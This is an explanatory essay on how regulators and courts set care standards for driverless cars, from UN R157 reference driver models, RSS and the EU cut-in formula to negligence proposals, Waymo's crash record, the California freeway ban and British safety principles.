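The best-known reference drivers are in UN Regulation 157, from UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules for most of Europe, Japan and many other countries. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h and can ask the human to take over. It forbids these systems from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, whereas the European Commission's regulation on robotaxis mentions only a manually driven one.

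An annex explains how to decide which collisions are preventable when another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Engineers take realistic ranges of speeds and gaps from traffic data, simulate many combinations and see where a modelled driver crashes. Collisions that the modelled driver avoids are preventable, and the system must avoid them too. The rest are unpreventable by human standards, though under the annex the system is still expected to avoid some of them.

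The annex contains two modelled drivers. Wang and colleagues call the simpler one the Japanese driver model, after the experts who proposed it. When a car in the next lane cuts in, the model works through these steps:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the middle of its lane without any response.
2. Once it strays further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
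3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes can come on.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. TTC is the number of seconds until the two cars would collide if both kept their present speed and course.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road.

Braking that starts at the 2-second threshold prevents a collision at any closing speed up to about 93 km/h. The fixed delay of 1.15 seconds is more of a problem, because a person would probably react faster to a sharper swerve and the model does not allow for this. If the other car is 1.8 m wide, starts from the middle of a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is only 10 cm over the line when the modelled driver starts to brake. At 1 m/s it is 68 cm over, and at 2 m/s its whole width is already in the modelled driver's lane.

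The other driver model is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed to represent someone who slows down before an emergency develops. Its lateral check tests whether the neighboring car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the driver's path before the driver had passed it. If so, a longitudinal check compares the gap between the cars with two distances. At the longer distance, the driver could react in 0.75 seconds and stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², even if the other car braked at 7 m/s². At the shorter distance, stopping in time would take the model's maximum braking of 6 m/s². If the gap is greater than the longer distance, the driver does nothing. If it is between the two, braking rises in proportion to the danger, up to 4 m/s². "Fuzzy" refers to this sliding scale between safe and unsafe. A further calculation uses the closing speed to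 detect an imminent collision and raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s².

Suppose a driver is travelling at 108 km/h, 70 m behind a car travelling at 90 km/h in the next lane. The gap is between the longer distance of 94 m and the shorter distance of 55 m, so the driver brakes at about 2.5 m/s² if the lateral check detects a risk. The driver needs almost 16 seconds to pass the other car, and the two cars are about 1.7 m apart sideways. A sideways drift of 11 cm per second is therefore enough to trigger the check, and people drift that fast without meaning to change lanes.

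*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by Mattas and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, argues for this more cautious driver. The regulation's models at the time allowed only no reaction or full braking. They ignored the defensive driver, who slows a little to avoid emergencies. Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations, and that their model was the best of the four they tested at classifying situations from real traffic.

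A modelled driver that avoids more collisions sets a stricter standard for machines, and the industry had reservations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists documents from the negotiations, including a July 2021 submission by the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers titled "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model" (ALKS stands for automated lane-keeping system). The annex now includes both driver models as "guidance" without ranking them, although they can give different results on whether a given collision was preventable.

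### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Mattas and colleagues had used recordings of everyday motorway driving, where near-crashes are rare. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both modelled drivers on real emergencies. Their recordings came from an American study that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search for dangerous cut-ins found 685 events, only three of them crashes. An earlier project reviewed 209 of these and kept those in which an undistracted driver had braked on a fairly straight road. It excluded drivers who had steered to avoid a collision, because the UN models can only brake. After further checks of video quality, 38 near-crashes remained.

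Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each near-crash from the video and removed the human driver's response. The simulated car kept a constant speed from the moment the real driver had begun to slow until the modelled driver braked. The other car always followed its recorded path. As a baseline, the researchers also ran each event with no braking at all. The cars collided in 24 events and missed each other in the other 14.

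| | Human drivers | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The Japanese model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It crashed in three of the 24 events where braking was needed, and in all three the other car was moving sideways quickly. This pattern is expected from the model's fixed delay. There was no collision in the four events where the model did not brake.

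The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision but often braked for reasons the human drivers ignored. It braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five of them. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Japanese model is neither competent nor careful in these near-crashes, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

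Olleja and colleagues think the human drivers in their sample were, on balance, about average or somewhat worse. The sample excluded crashes, but these made up less than half a percent of the original events, so leaving them out made little difference. Excluding distracted drivers probably did favor safer ones. However, 66 percent of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32 percent of American license holders, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. The recordings also left out drivers who slowed so early that they never needed to brake hard. A careful driver model should therefore have braked earlier than these drivers did, which makes the Japanese model's delay look worse and the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking more defensible.

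Because the sample has only 24 events, three of them collisions, the model's true failure rate in such emergencies could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 percent. The study also covers only cut-ins, and it compares when braking began rather than how hard it was. The Fuzzy Safety Model often starts with light braking, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop if the other car stays in its lane.

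If the modelled driver reacts too slowly, the regulator will excuse a system for crashes that ordinary people avoid. An oversensitive model makes the standard too strict, sometimes because it avoids a crash by luck. Suppose another car drifts slightly, straightens up and then swerves across two seconds later. The Fuzzy Safety Model may avoid the collision because it had already braked for the meaningless drift, and the regulator would then count the collision as preventable even though a careful person could not have prevented it. A manufacturer that copied this behaviour to be safe might sell a car that brakes needlessly, which annoys its passengers and surprises the drivers behind.

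Olleja and colleagues would fix the models by adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the lane, so that the modelled driver reacts quickly to a swerve and ignores a drift. They also want researchers to validate any such model on crashes and near-crashes for every type of situation it covers, and to compare braking times as well as the number of collisions. They suggest running experiments on how close people let other vehicles come before they feel uncomfortable, and using those limits as triggers. They leave open whether regulations should contain such models.

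UNECE does not appear to have revised either model. Between March 2023 and June 2025, it adopted four supplements to the current version of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarizes them as covering topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as adopted in June 2026, does not use such models.

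### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo developed a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) to address the problem of urgency. It represents a driver who expects other road users to behave in certain ways, such as staying in their lane, and who starts to respond when events contradict those expectations. A sharp swerve does so almost at once, but a slow drift resembles ordinary wandering for longer, so the response comes later. NIEON then brakes much like the Japanese model, with force that builds steadily to a maximum, but it can also steer around the danger. Wang and colleagues call it a pioneering model for combining braking and steering, though they note that Waymo had not fully described how it generates the steering path.

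In a 2022 paper, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared NIEON with the company's software. They reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted each system for the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. Waymo's software prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent.

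Waymo's software prevented one more crash in every eight than NIEON did, which is a small difference in a set drawn from a single suburb, and Waymo built both the software and the benchmark. NIEON's own score may be the more useful result. If an attentive driver would have prevented most of these deaths, a rule requiring machines to match that driver would be far stricter than one requiring them to match the average driver. But the comparison covers only crashes that somebody else started, so it provides no evidence on whether the software creates dangers that a careful person would not.

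### The European cut-in rule

A regulator can also skip the modelled human and specify directly what the machine must achieve. The European Commission did this in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. When another road user cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, β is the system's maximum braking, ρ is the time it needs to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The clock starts when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane.

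The first term is halved because a car that sheds its excess speed at a steady rate closes the gap at half the original speed difference on average, so it needs half the distance it would have covered in that time without braking. The last term is halved because the brakes deliver about half their force on average while they build up. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the formula gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, a gap of about 27 m. The UN's lane-keeping regulation contains a nearly identical formula that replaces the last two terms with 0.35 seconds, giving 1.74 seconds.

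Although a tenth of a second is a machine's reaction time, the rule comes out close to the Japanese model when a typical car cuts in at 1 m/s sideways. The modelled driver would need about 1.77 seconds from the same starting point, slightly more than the rule allows the machine. If the other car moves across at only 0.5 m/s, the modelled driver starts braking before that car is 30 cm over the line and would need only about one second. The formula then does not require the machine to avoid collisions that even the slower of the UN's two modelled drivers would avoid.

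The rule also excludes very fast cut-ins, because it applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. If visibility is counted from when the other car leaves the middle of its lane, a car that crosses at 2 m/s is visible for less than 0.72 seconds. The rule therefore doesn't cover some of the swerves that the human drivers handled but the Japanese model did not.

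For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation lowers β to 2.4 m/s², because hard braking would throw people to the floor. The required TTC at 60 km/h then rises to 3.63 seconds. If a car cuts in at a TTC of three seconds, an ordinary robotaxi must avoid hitting it, but the shuttle may not have to. There are good reasons for the lower value, but choosing it is also a judgment about who should bear a risk, and the regulation includes it in a list of braking parameters.

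Some other rules in the same annex describe consideration for other people more directly. A system that turns across traffic should not make approaching drivers slow down. If dense traffic makes this impossible, it must leave them 1.5 seconds to react and enough time to brake no harder than 3 m/s². A manufacturer may use figures other than the annex's only if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports its case with data from the road.

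For a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, the 2022 text requires the system to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h, or about 12 mph, before impact. The rule does not apply in California, but the Santa Monica crash shows how it would work. By Waymo's figures, its car slowed by a little over 11 mph, which would be close to the required reduction, while the modelled human slowed by only 3 mph and would have fallen far short. The rule measures the reduction in speed and does not count a slower approach in the car's favour, so a car that approached at 25 mph could hit the child at more than 12 mph and still pass.

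### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for all of driving. They offered it as a precise version of the duty of care. Sogokon and colleagues list its five rules. A car must not run into the back of another, and it must not cut in "recklessly". It should not insist on its right of way, and it should take extra care where it cannot see far. It must also prevent any accident it can prevent without causing a different one.

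Most drivers would agree with all five. The substance lies in the mathematics that defines words such as "recklessly". The rule against hitting someone from behind, for example, becomes a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at c, while the rear car accelerates at a for the response time ρ and then brakes at b, the minimum braking it commits to. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

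Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes. If it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the required following distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 40.3 m and the distance to 36.3 m. The familiar advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives 40 m, which is enough if the rear car brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more.

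Both distances satisfy the same theorem, which guarantees that no car hits the one in front as long as every car keeps within the theorem's assumptions. The proof cannot determine which value of b is reasonable. A single lane of cars at 56.5 m spacing carries about 1,200 cars an hour, against about 1,750 at 36.3 m, and other drivers are more likely to cut into the longer gap. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² may be unable to brake that hard on a wet road or with worn tires. Choosing b therefore means comparing burden with risk, as in Hand's test. RSS is useful because it shows exactly where that comparison must be made, but an engineer or a regulator has to make it.

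The same thing happens whenever someone translates a traffic law into mathematics. German law forbids an overtaking driver to endanger anyone following in the lane they move into. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues had to supply their own definition of "endangered" when they formalized part of that law. Aviation rules are no easier to formalize. When Webster and colleagues tried to prove that an unmanned aircraft obeyed the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words, they formalized three short passages. One required aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, which is simple to state precisely. Their method could not handle rules that refer to a pilot's skill.

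IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. Developers can use RSS or another model, provided that they account for everything on the list. The standard does not set the values, so two companies could both comply even if one assumed that hidden pedestrians walk and the other that they run. A regulator or expert witness who knows what each company assumed can still argue about whether it was reasonable, which is much harder when the assumptions are implicit in the software.

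Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS aims only to ensure that the car does not cause an accident, and so cannot be blamed for one, when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring a car to prevent accidents that would be someone else's fault, but it applies only once an accident threatens. A careful driver who sees a car weaving ahead will drop back well beyond the minimum distance, even though any crash would be the other driver's fault. A court may also expect drivers to guard against obvious carelessness by others. Mattas and colleagues make the related criticism that in RSS, as in the older UN models, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully.

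### Care before the emergency

Most of these models take effect when a conflict begins, but much of what people mean by careful driving happens earlier. In the Santa Monica case, a car travelling at 17 mph would need about 6.4 m to stop if it took 0.3 seconds to start braking and then braked at 7 m/s². At 10 mph, it would need about 2.8 m. NIEON's response begins only once the child appears, so it does not test the choice of speed before then.

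The UN's lane-keeping regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" toward pedestrians and cutting-in vehicles, but gives no number for it. RSS goes further with its rule that, where visibility is limited, a car should assume someone may emerge from behind an obstacle and choose its speed accordingly. That speed again depends on a parameter, here how fast the hidden person is assumed to move. If engineers assume that a hidden child might run out at 3 m/s from a gap only 1.5 m to the side of the car, the car has half a second to respond and would have to crawl past every line of stopped vehicles in the city. If they assume walking pace, the car could go faster but would sometimes hit a running child. They could assume running children only near schools at drop-off, which is probably what a careful parent does, but then the software needs data on school locations and drop-off times.

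Competent driving also requires more than avoiding collisions. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that gets through a busy parking garage without hitting anything and then parks across two spaces. The car would pass any test that uses time to collision, but nobody would call it competent. The paper proposes listing the skills that each kind of situation requires, such as obeying a bystander who directs traffic after a crash, and scoring each skill on ten qualities that include anticipation, patience and communication. Pass marks would come from data on good driving, and the scores would add up to one overall result for the regulator.

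This is closer to how a driving examiner thinks, but Reddy and colleagues have not yet set the pass marks or tested the scheme in simulation. An overall score also has the same problem as a limit on total risk, because a car could earn enough points for patience and good parking to make up for a weakness near schools. The UN's models are narrower. They cover only three situations, and a developer can tune software to those. Within those situations, though, the models give a clear result for a particular collision. Because the regulation had published every parameter, Olleja and colleagues could show that the result was sometimes wrong.

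## Judging each crash against a reasonable driver

Courts judge whatever happened in each crash and are not limited to three kinds of emergency. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want courts to judge driverless cars the same way, by comparing each car with an attentive and unimpaired human driver in the same situation. The manufacturer would be liable for harm caused by the car's driving only if the car reduced the danger less than that driver would have.

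American law has no settled place for such a claim. States make the rules for drivers, the federal government makes the rules for vehicle equipment, and driving software could fall under either. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that the law treat the software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction like the rule that a company is a person. State courts could then apply the ordinary law of careless driving without waiting for the federal government to decide who is liable.

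Injured people could still bring product liability claims, but Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that negligence is the cheaper and more efficient route for an everyday crash. A pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light could prove carelessness by showing that the light was red. A design defect claim might need experts to examine the software and describe a safer alternative.

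### The argument against averages

Koopman and Widen's case against relying on a fleet's average has four steps:

1. Negligence concerns a particular act.
2. A good record excuses no particular breach. Someone with 40 clean years who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is as guilty as anyone else, though the record may reduce the penalty. Saving a thousand lives, they write, does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide".
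3. Software that replaces a driver should meet the standard that applied to the driver.
4. A fleet's average therefore cannot show that one of its cars took reasonable care on a given occasion.

The first two steps describe how courts already treat people. Geistfeld would reject the third because he treats a crash as a sample of a design that the whole fleet shares. But the shared design can also count against the manufacturer. If every car would have run that light, the error will recur until someone changes the software, which makes it more serious than one person's lapse.

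This conclusion concerns only blame for a single crash. A regulator deciding whether to release a fleet also needs to know how much total harm to expect. Koopman and Widen accept this, and treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient.

Koopman and Widen also point out that an average can hide bad driving by the software. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, and the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same robotaxi might do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the safety benefit of the brakes offsets the harm from the software's mistakes. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off, though their crash rate was still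 much lower than that of the average American vehicle.

### A red light, a school bus and a left turn

In Koopman and Widen's first hypothetical case, a licensed driver starts the car, reclines the seat as the manufacturer invites customers to do, and falls asleep. An hour later the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. The police arrest the sleeper. Running the light would normally be enough to show that a human driver was negligent, and Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer to the same rule, even if its fleet had halved deaths elsewhere.

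The reasonable-driver test can determine who pays for a crash without requiring the manufacturer to withdraw the fleet. A trucking company whose driver kills someone pays damages and usually stays in business, and a robotaxi company could do the same while its other cars go on preventing deaths.

Compensation seems a much worse answer in the second case. The fleet also halves total deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. If human drivers would have killed ten people of all ages, the fleet kills five children, which is a 50 percent improvement on average. A crash-by-crash review would probably find five breaches, since attentive drivers stop for a school bus letting children off, and it would also show that all five came from the same fault.

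Koopman and Widen concede that such a neat pattern is unlikely, but the underlying problem is real. They took the idea from a 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a student leaving a bus. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that one school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

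They call this kind of change "risk transfer", meaning that total harm falls but some of it moves onto an identifiable group. They would not allow any net transfer onto vulnerable people. The reasonable-driver test will catch many such transfers but not all. A fleet that saved time by routing its cars past schools would expose more children to traffic, even if every car drove faultlessly.

The third case is harder to judge. Late at night, a driverless car starts to turn left across a multi-lane road. An oncoming car is speeding in a turn-only lane, so the software predicts that it will slow down and turn. Instead, the oncoming car goes straight without slowing. The driverless car makes an emergency stop in the other car's lane, and the collision injures several people. The company says that the other driver was more at fault and that the injuries should not count against its safety record.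 Koopman and Widen based the example on a crash that Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, reported to California in June 2022.

The speeding driver was plainly careless, but the automated car's turn was careless too. Its software relied on the other driver making a maneuver he or she had given no sign of making, and a car arriving at the legal speed with the same timing would probably have hit the automated car too. The automated car then stopped in about the worst place available. Waiting a few seconds before turning would have caused almost no inconvenience on a nearly empty road. Koopman and Widen conclude that a computer driver must expect other people's ordinary offences, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs, entering a junction just after the light turns red and crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

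### Counting crashes that were someone else's fault

For the same reason, they want regulators to compare automated cars with human drivers on both at-fault crash rate and total crash rate. Suppose human drivers on certain streets have four crashes per million miles and are at fault in half of them. The table compares these drivers with two invented fleets.

| Crashes per million miles | At fault | Not at fault | Total |
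|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Timid fleet | 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Bold fleet | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The timid fleet brakes for no visible reason, and the cars behind run into it. The law normally blames the driver behind, so the fleet passes a comparison of at-fault crashes but fails one of total crashes, because it has made the streets more dangerous. The bold fleet passes the comparison of total crashes because it is good at avoiding other people's mistakes, but it makes too many of its own to pass the at-fault comparison.

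Companies could still abuse the first number by calling their cars blameless in any crash that was mostly someone else's fault. Koopman and Widen would allow this only if the car's share of the fault was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent. This is stricter than the law on damages. Some American states bar a claim by anyone who was at least half to blame, so the speeding driver in the left-turn case might recover nothing there. A safety record based on successful claims would then miss a crash that the software could easily have avoided.

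### What Waymo's crash record shows

The best independent test of these ideas comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Many of these describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

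Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

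Waymo's cars clearly crash less often overall than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the primary contributor in five of its 64 crashes, and possibly in five more. They give no matching figure for human drivers, but if people were the main cause of half their crashes, they would have caused about 100 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also don't behave like the timid fleet. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though this figure rests on 13 crashes and the difference could still be due to chance.

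These judgments of fault are based on the companies' own descriptions, some of them heavily redacted. A car can also drive carelessly without being the primary contributor to a crash, as in the left-turn case.

The comparison is with average drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating them does not by itself make a deployment safe. A fleet can comfortably beat the average and still fall short of the reasonable driver a court has in mind. If attentive, sober drivers crash half as often as the average, Waymo's overall crash rate would still be 37 percent lower than theirs. In San Francisco, however, Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles against 2.40 for human drivers, so its rate there would be about 30 percent higher than that of attentive, sober drivers. With only 25 Waymo crashes in the city, that difference could be due to chance.

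The crash counts are also too small to detect a risk transfer. Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than that of human drivers. The true rate could be anywhere from about 60 percent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, but they later began to, at least until recently. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

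California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV blamed "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The company also restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance.

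Koopman and Widen's two counts both leave out these trips because nobody crashed. The trips very slightly lowered Waymo's crash rate by adding miles. But a careful driver does not enter a closed road with workers on it, and a person who did could expect a ticket.

One such mistake would be weak evidence against the company. People drive into work zones too, and without rates for both we can't tell who does it more. The repetition is harder to excuse because Waymo's cars had already entered construction zones on May 18, and the company had paused its freeway service and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions. It resumed the service later in the year, after corrective measures that evidently did not work well enough. A court could therefore examine the care Waymo took in sending the cars back, as well as how they drove.

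Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, holds nearly the opposite view. In a statement on the IIHS study that Smart Cities Dive reported in July, he wanted the technology "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single incident or viral video. That is sound advice for deciding whether robotaxis reduce crashes overall, but it works badly for road workers. They make up a tiny share of the people a robotaxi passes, so several would have to be hit before the data became convincing.

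American regulators mostly act on particular behaviours. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that NHTSA has not historically considered a vehicle's net effect on risk when deciding on recalls. Tesla's rolling stops led to a recall because the software drove through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate. California now also has a procedure for single violations. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV spokesman explains that the department will review each police notice and decide what the manufacturer must fix. A company can lose its permit for repeated violations.

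### Whether the benchmark should be human

Other scholars agree that courts should judge what the machine did, but doubt that a human driver is the right comparison. In "The Reasonable Computer" (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott worries that strict liability will discourage companies from replacing dangerous human drivers. Under his proposal, a supplier who could show that its machine was safer overall than a reasonable person would face only a negligence claim. The court would then decide who pays by examining what the machine did in that crash instead of how it was designed. Once computers are safer than people, Abbott would also judge human drivers against the computer.

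Karni Chagal-Feferkorn begins "The Reasonable Algorithm" (2018) by pointing out that the law treats an injury from a doctor's wrong diagnosis quite differently from one caused by a program's identical error. Chagal-Feferkorn proposes a reasonableness standard for algorithms, and in a 2021 article develops one that accounts for how their decisions differ from human ones.

Those differences can also make a human benchmark too lenient, when a machine could easily do better than a person. Suppose a child runs into the road so late that no human could brake in time, but a working robotaxi, which reacts in a fraction of a second, would have stopped. If a software fault delays the brakes and the car hits the child at the speed a careful human would have, the driving was not careless under Widen and Koopman's test. The family would need a product liability claim, which is a good reason to keep both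 kinds of claim available. A standard based on Abbott's reasonable computer or Chagal-Feferkorn's reasonable algorithm would give them a more direct claim. The drawback is that jurors know a great deal about driving, but nobody has much experience of what a reasonable computer does.

Machines also make mistakes that people don't. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus and drove into its back half, because the software was tracking only the front half. Critics of the human benchmark can fairly say that a computer fails it with every such error, since any sober person would have seen the bus, but gets no credit for the crashes it avoids by never drinking or texting.

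Crashes that a fleet prevents do count in its favor, because nobody sues over them. If human drivers would have caused 100 careless crashes and a fleet causes 20 bizarre but equally serious ones, total damages fall by about four-fifths. However, drivers and their insurers would have paid for the 100, while the manufacturer pays for all of the 20. It can recover the cost through fares, much as drivers now pay premiums. A small company might not survive a bad software update that causes dozens of crashes in one morning, a kind of shared failure that is very rare among human drivers.

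A more practical weakness is that outsiders often cannot check the comparison. After the Santa Monica crash, The Robot Report noted that Waymo's figure for an attentive human driver was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video. Judging each crash this way therefore also requires a rule that makes companies hand over their recordings.

### From verdicts to a release limit

A verdict comes too late to guide a release decision, but evaluators can ask the same question a court would, whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash, about every crash in a test program. The safety requirement is then a cap on the number of crashes per million miles that a careful driver would have avoided.

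To apply the reasonable-driver standard, reviewers would collect every crash from test driving, including those that were mainly someone else's fault. They would then consider what a careful driver would have done in the car's place, starting early enough to include the choice of speed and the decision to turn. A reference driver model could make this comparison in the situations it covers. People would have to judge the rest. Teoh and colleagues did this by requiring at least two of three researchers to agree on each crash, or by settling the matter through discussion. They warn that reading every crash account by hand will become unmanageable as fleets grow.

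Suppose the cap were 0.2 avoidable crashes per million miles, and suppose a careful driver would have avoided only the five crashes in which Waymo's car was clearly the primary contributor. Five crashes in 50 million miles is a rate of 0.1, half the cap. But a regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below the cap would narrowly have to refuse approval, because a fleet with a true rate of 0.21 would have five or fewer avoidable crashes about one time in 20. A new company with no avoidable crashes would need about 15 million miles to pass. Waymo's count of avoidable crashes may also be higher than five, since its car was moving in 36 of the 64 crashes and a more defensive driver might have avoided some of those.

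A cap of this kind measures care much more directly than total deaths do, because it excludes crashes that no careful person could have prevented and doesn't count better brakes as better care. It would still need separate caps for children, cyclists and road workers, to detect a fleet that concentrated its errors on one group. Reviewers would also have to count serious violations that hurt nobody, or the cars on Route 101 would pass.

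Setting any cap above zero means accepting some careless crashes in advance, which no court would do for a human driver. Koopman and Widen ask that negligent driving be "vanishingly small" but do not give a figure, and a cap of zero would keep every car off the road. The compromise is tolerable if the cap is used only to decide whether cars may operate. The pedestrian hit at the red light would then keep a full claim against the manufacturer, even if it had met the cap.

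## Behavioural principles and safety cases in place of numbers

The British government considered and rejected a numerical target in 2026, although it was already committed to the careful-driver standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorizing it for the road. The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government published a draft of the statement on June 17 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

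The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three standards: the careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a system safer overall than the average driver. The Act allows ministers to require more than careful and competent driving, and some respondents wanted them to. The government declined because nobody had defined a better-than-careful driver, and because a stricter British standard would go beyond the international rules and delay cars that the government expects to save lives.

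### Britain's four reasons

Some of the people consulted suggested that the vehicles should have "x% fewer collisions than human drivers", or perform like the safest y percent of drivers. The government gave four reasons for not setting such a target.

British trials are small and cover few places, so they are expected to produce too little data for statistically significant results for some years. Suppose a trial has 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or five million miles in total. British roads had about one death or serious injury per 11 million vehicle miles in 2024, so ordinary drivers would have about a 64 percent chance of covering the same distance without a death or serious injury.

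There is also no agreed benchmark. Safety varies between types of road, and data for a single locality are often sparse. A target that is too strict keeps useful cars off the road, while one that is too lenient achieves little.

The official statistics, which rely on police records, miss some collisions, and some forces have had trouble collecting data. These gaps hardly affect national trends, but they make local comparisons unreliable, including the one needed for a robotaxi service that operates in one city.

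Finally, the transport secretary has to authorize a vehicle before it has a record of deaths and injuries on British roads, so crash statistics are not available in time for the decision.

The lack of data will matter less as fleets grow. The government already cites a study in which Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The cars drove those miles in the United States, but the draft principles require comparisons with similar places and with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

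All four reasons concern crash statistics and are weak objections to numerical limits on conduct. An engineer can test on a track, before release and without police records, whether a car slows to 10 mph beside stopped vehicles or meets the European cut-in formula. The consultation does not discuss such requirements. The government will also need a benchmark eventually, because the Act requires it to report each year on whether the vehicles are meeting both aims.

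### Ten principles and a driving examiner

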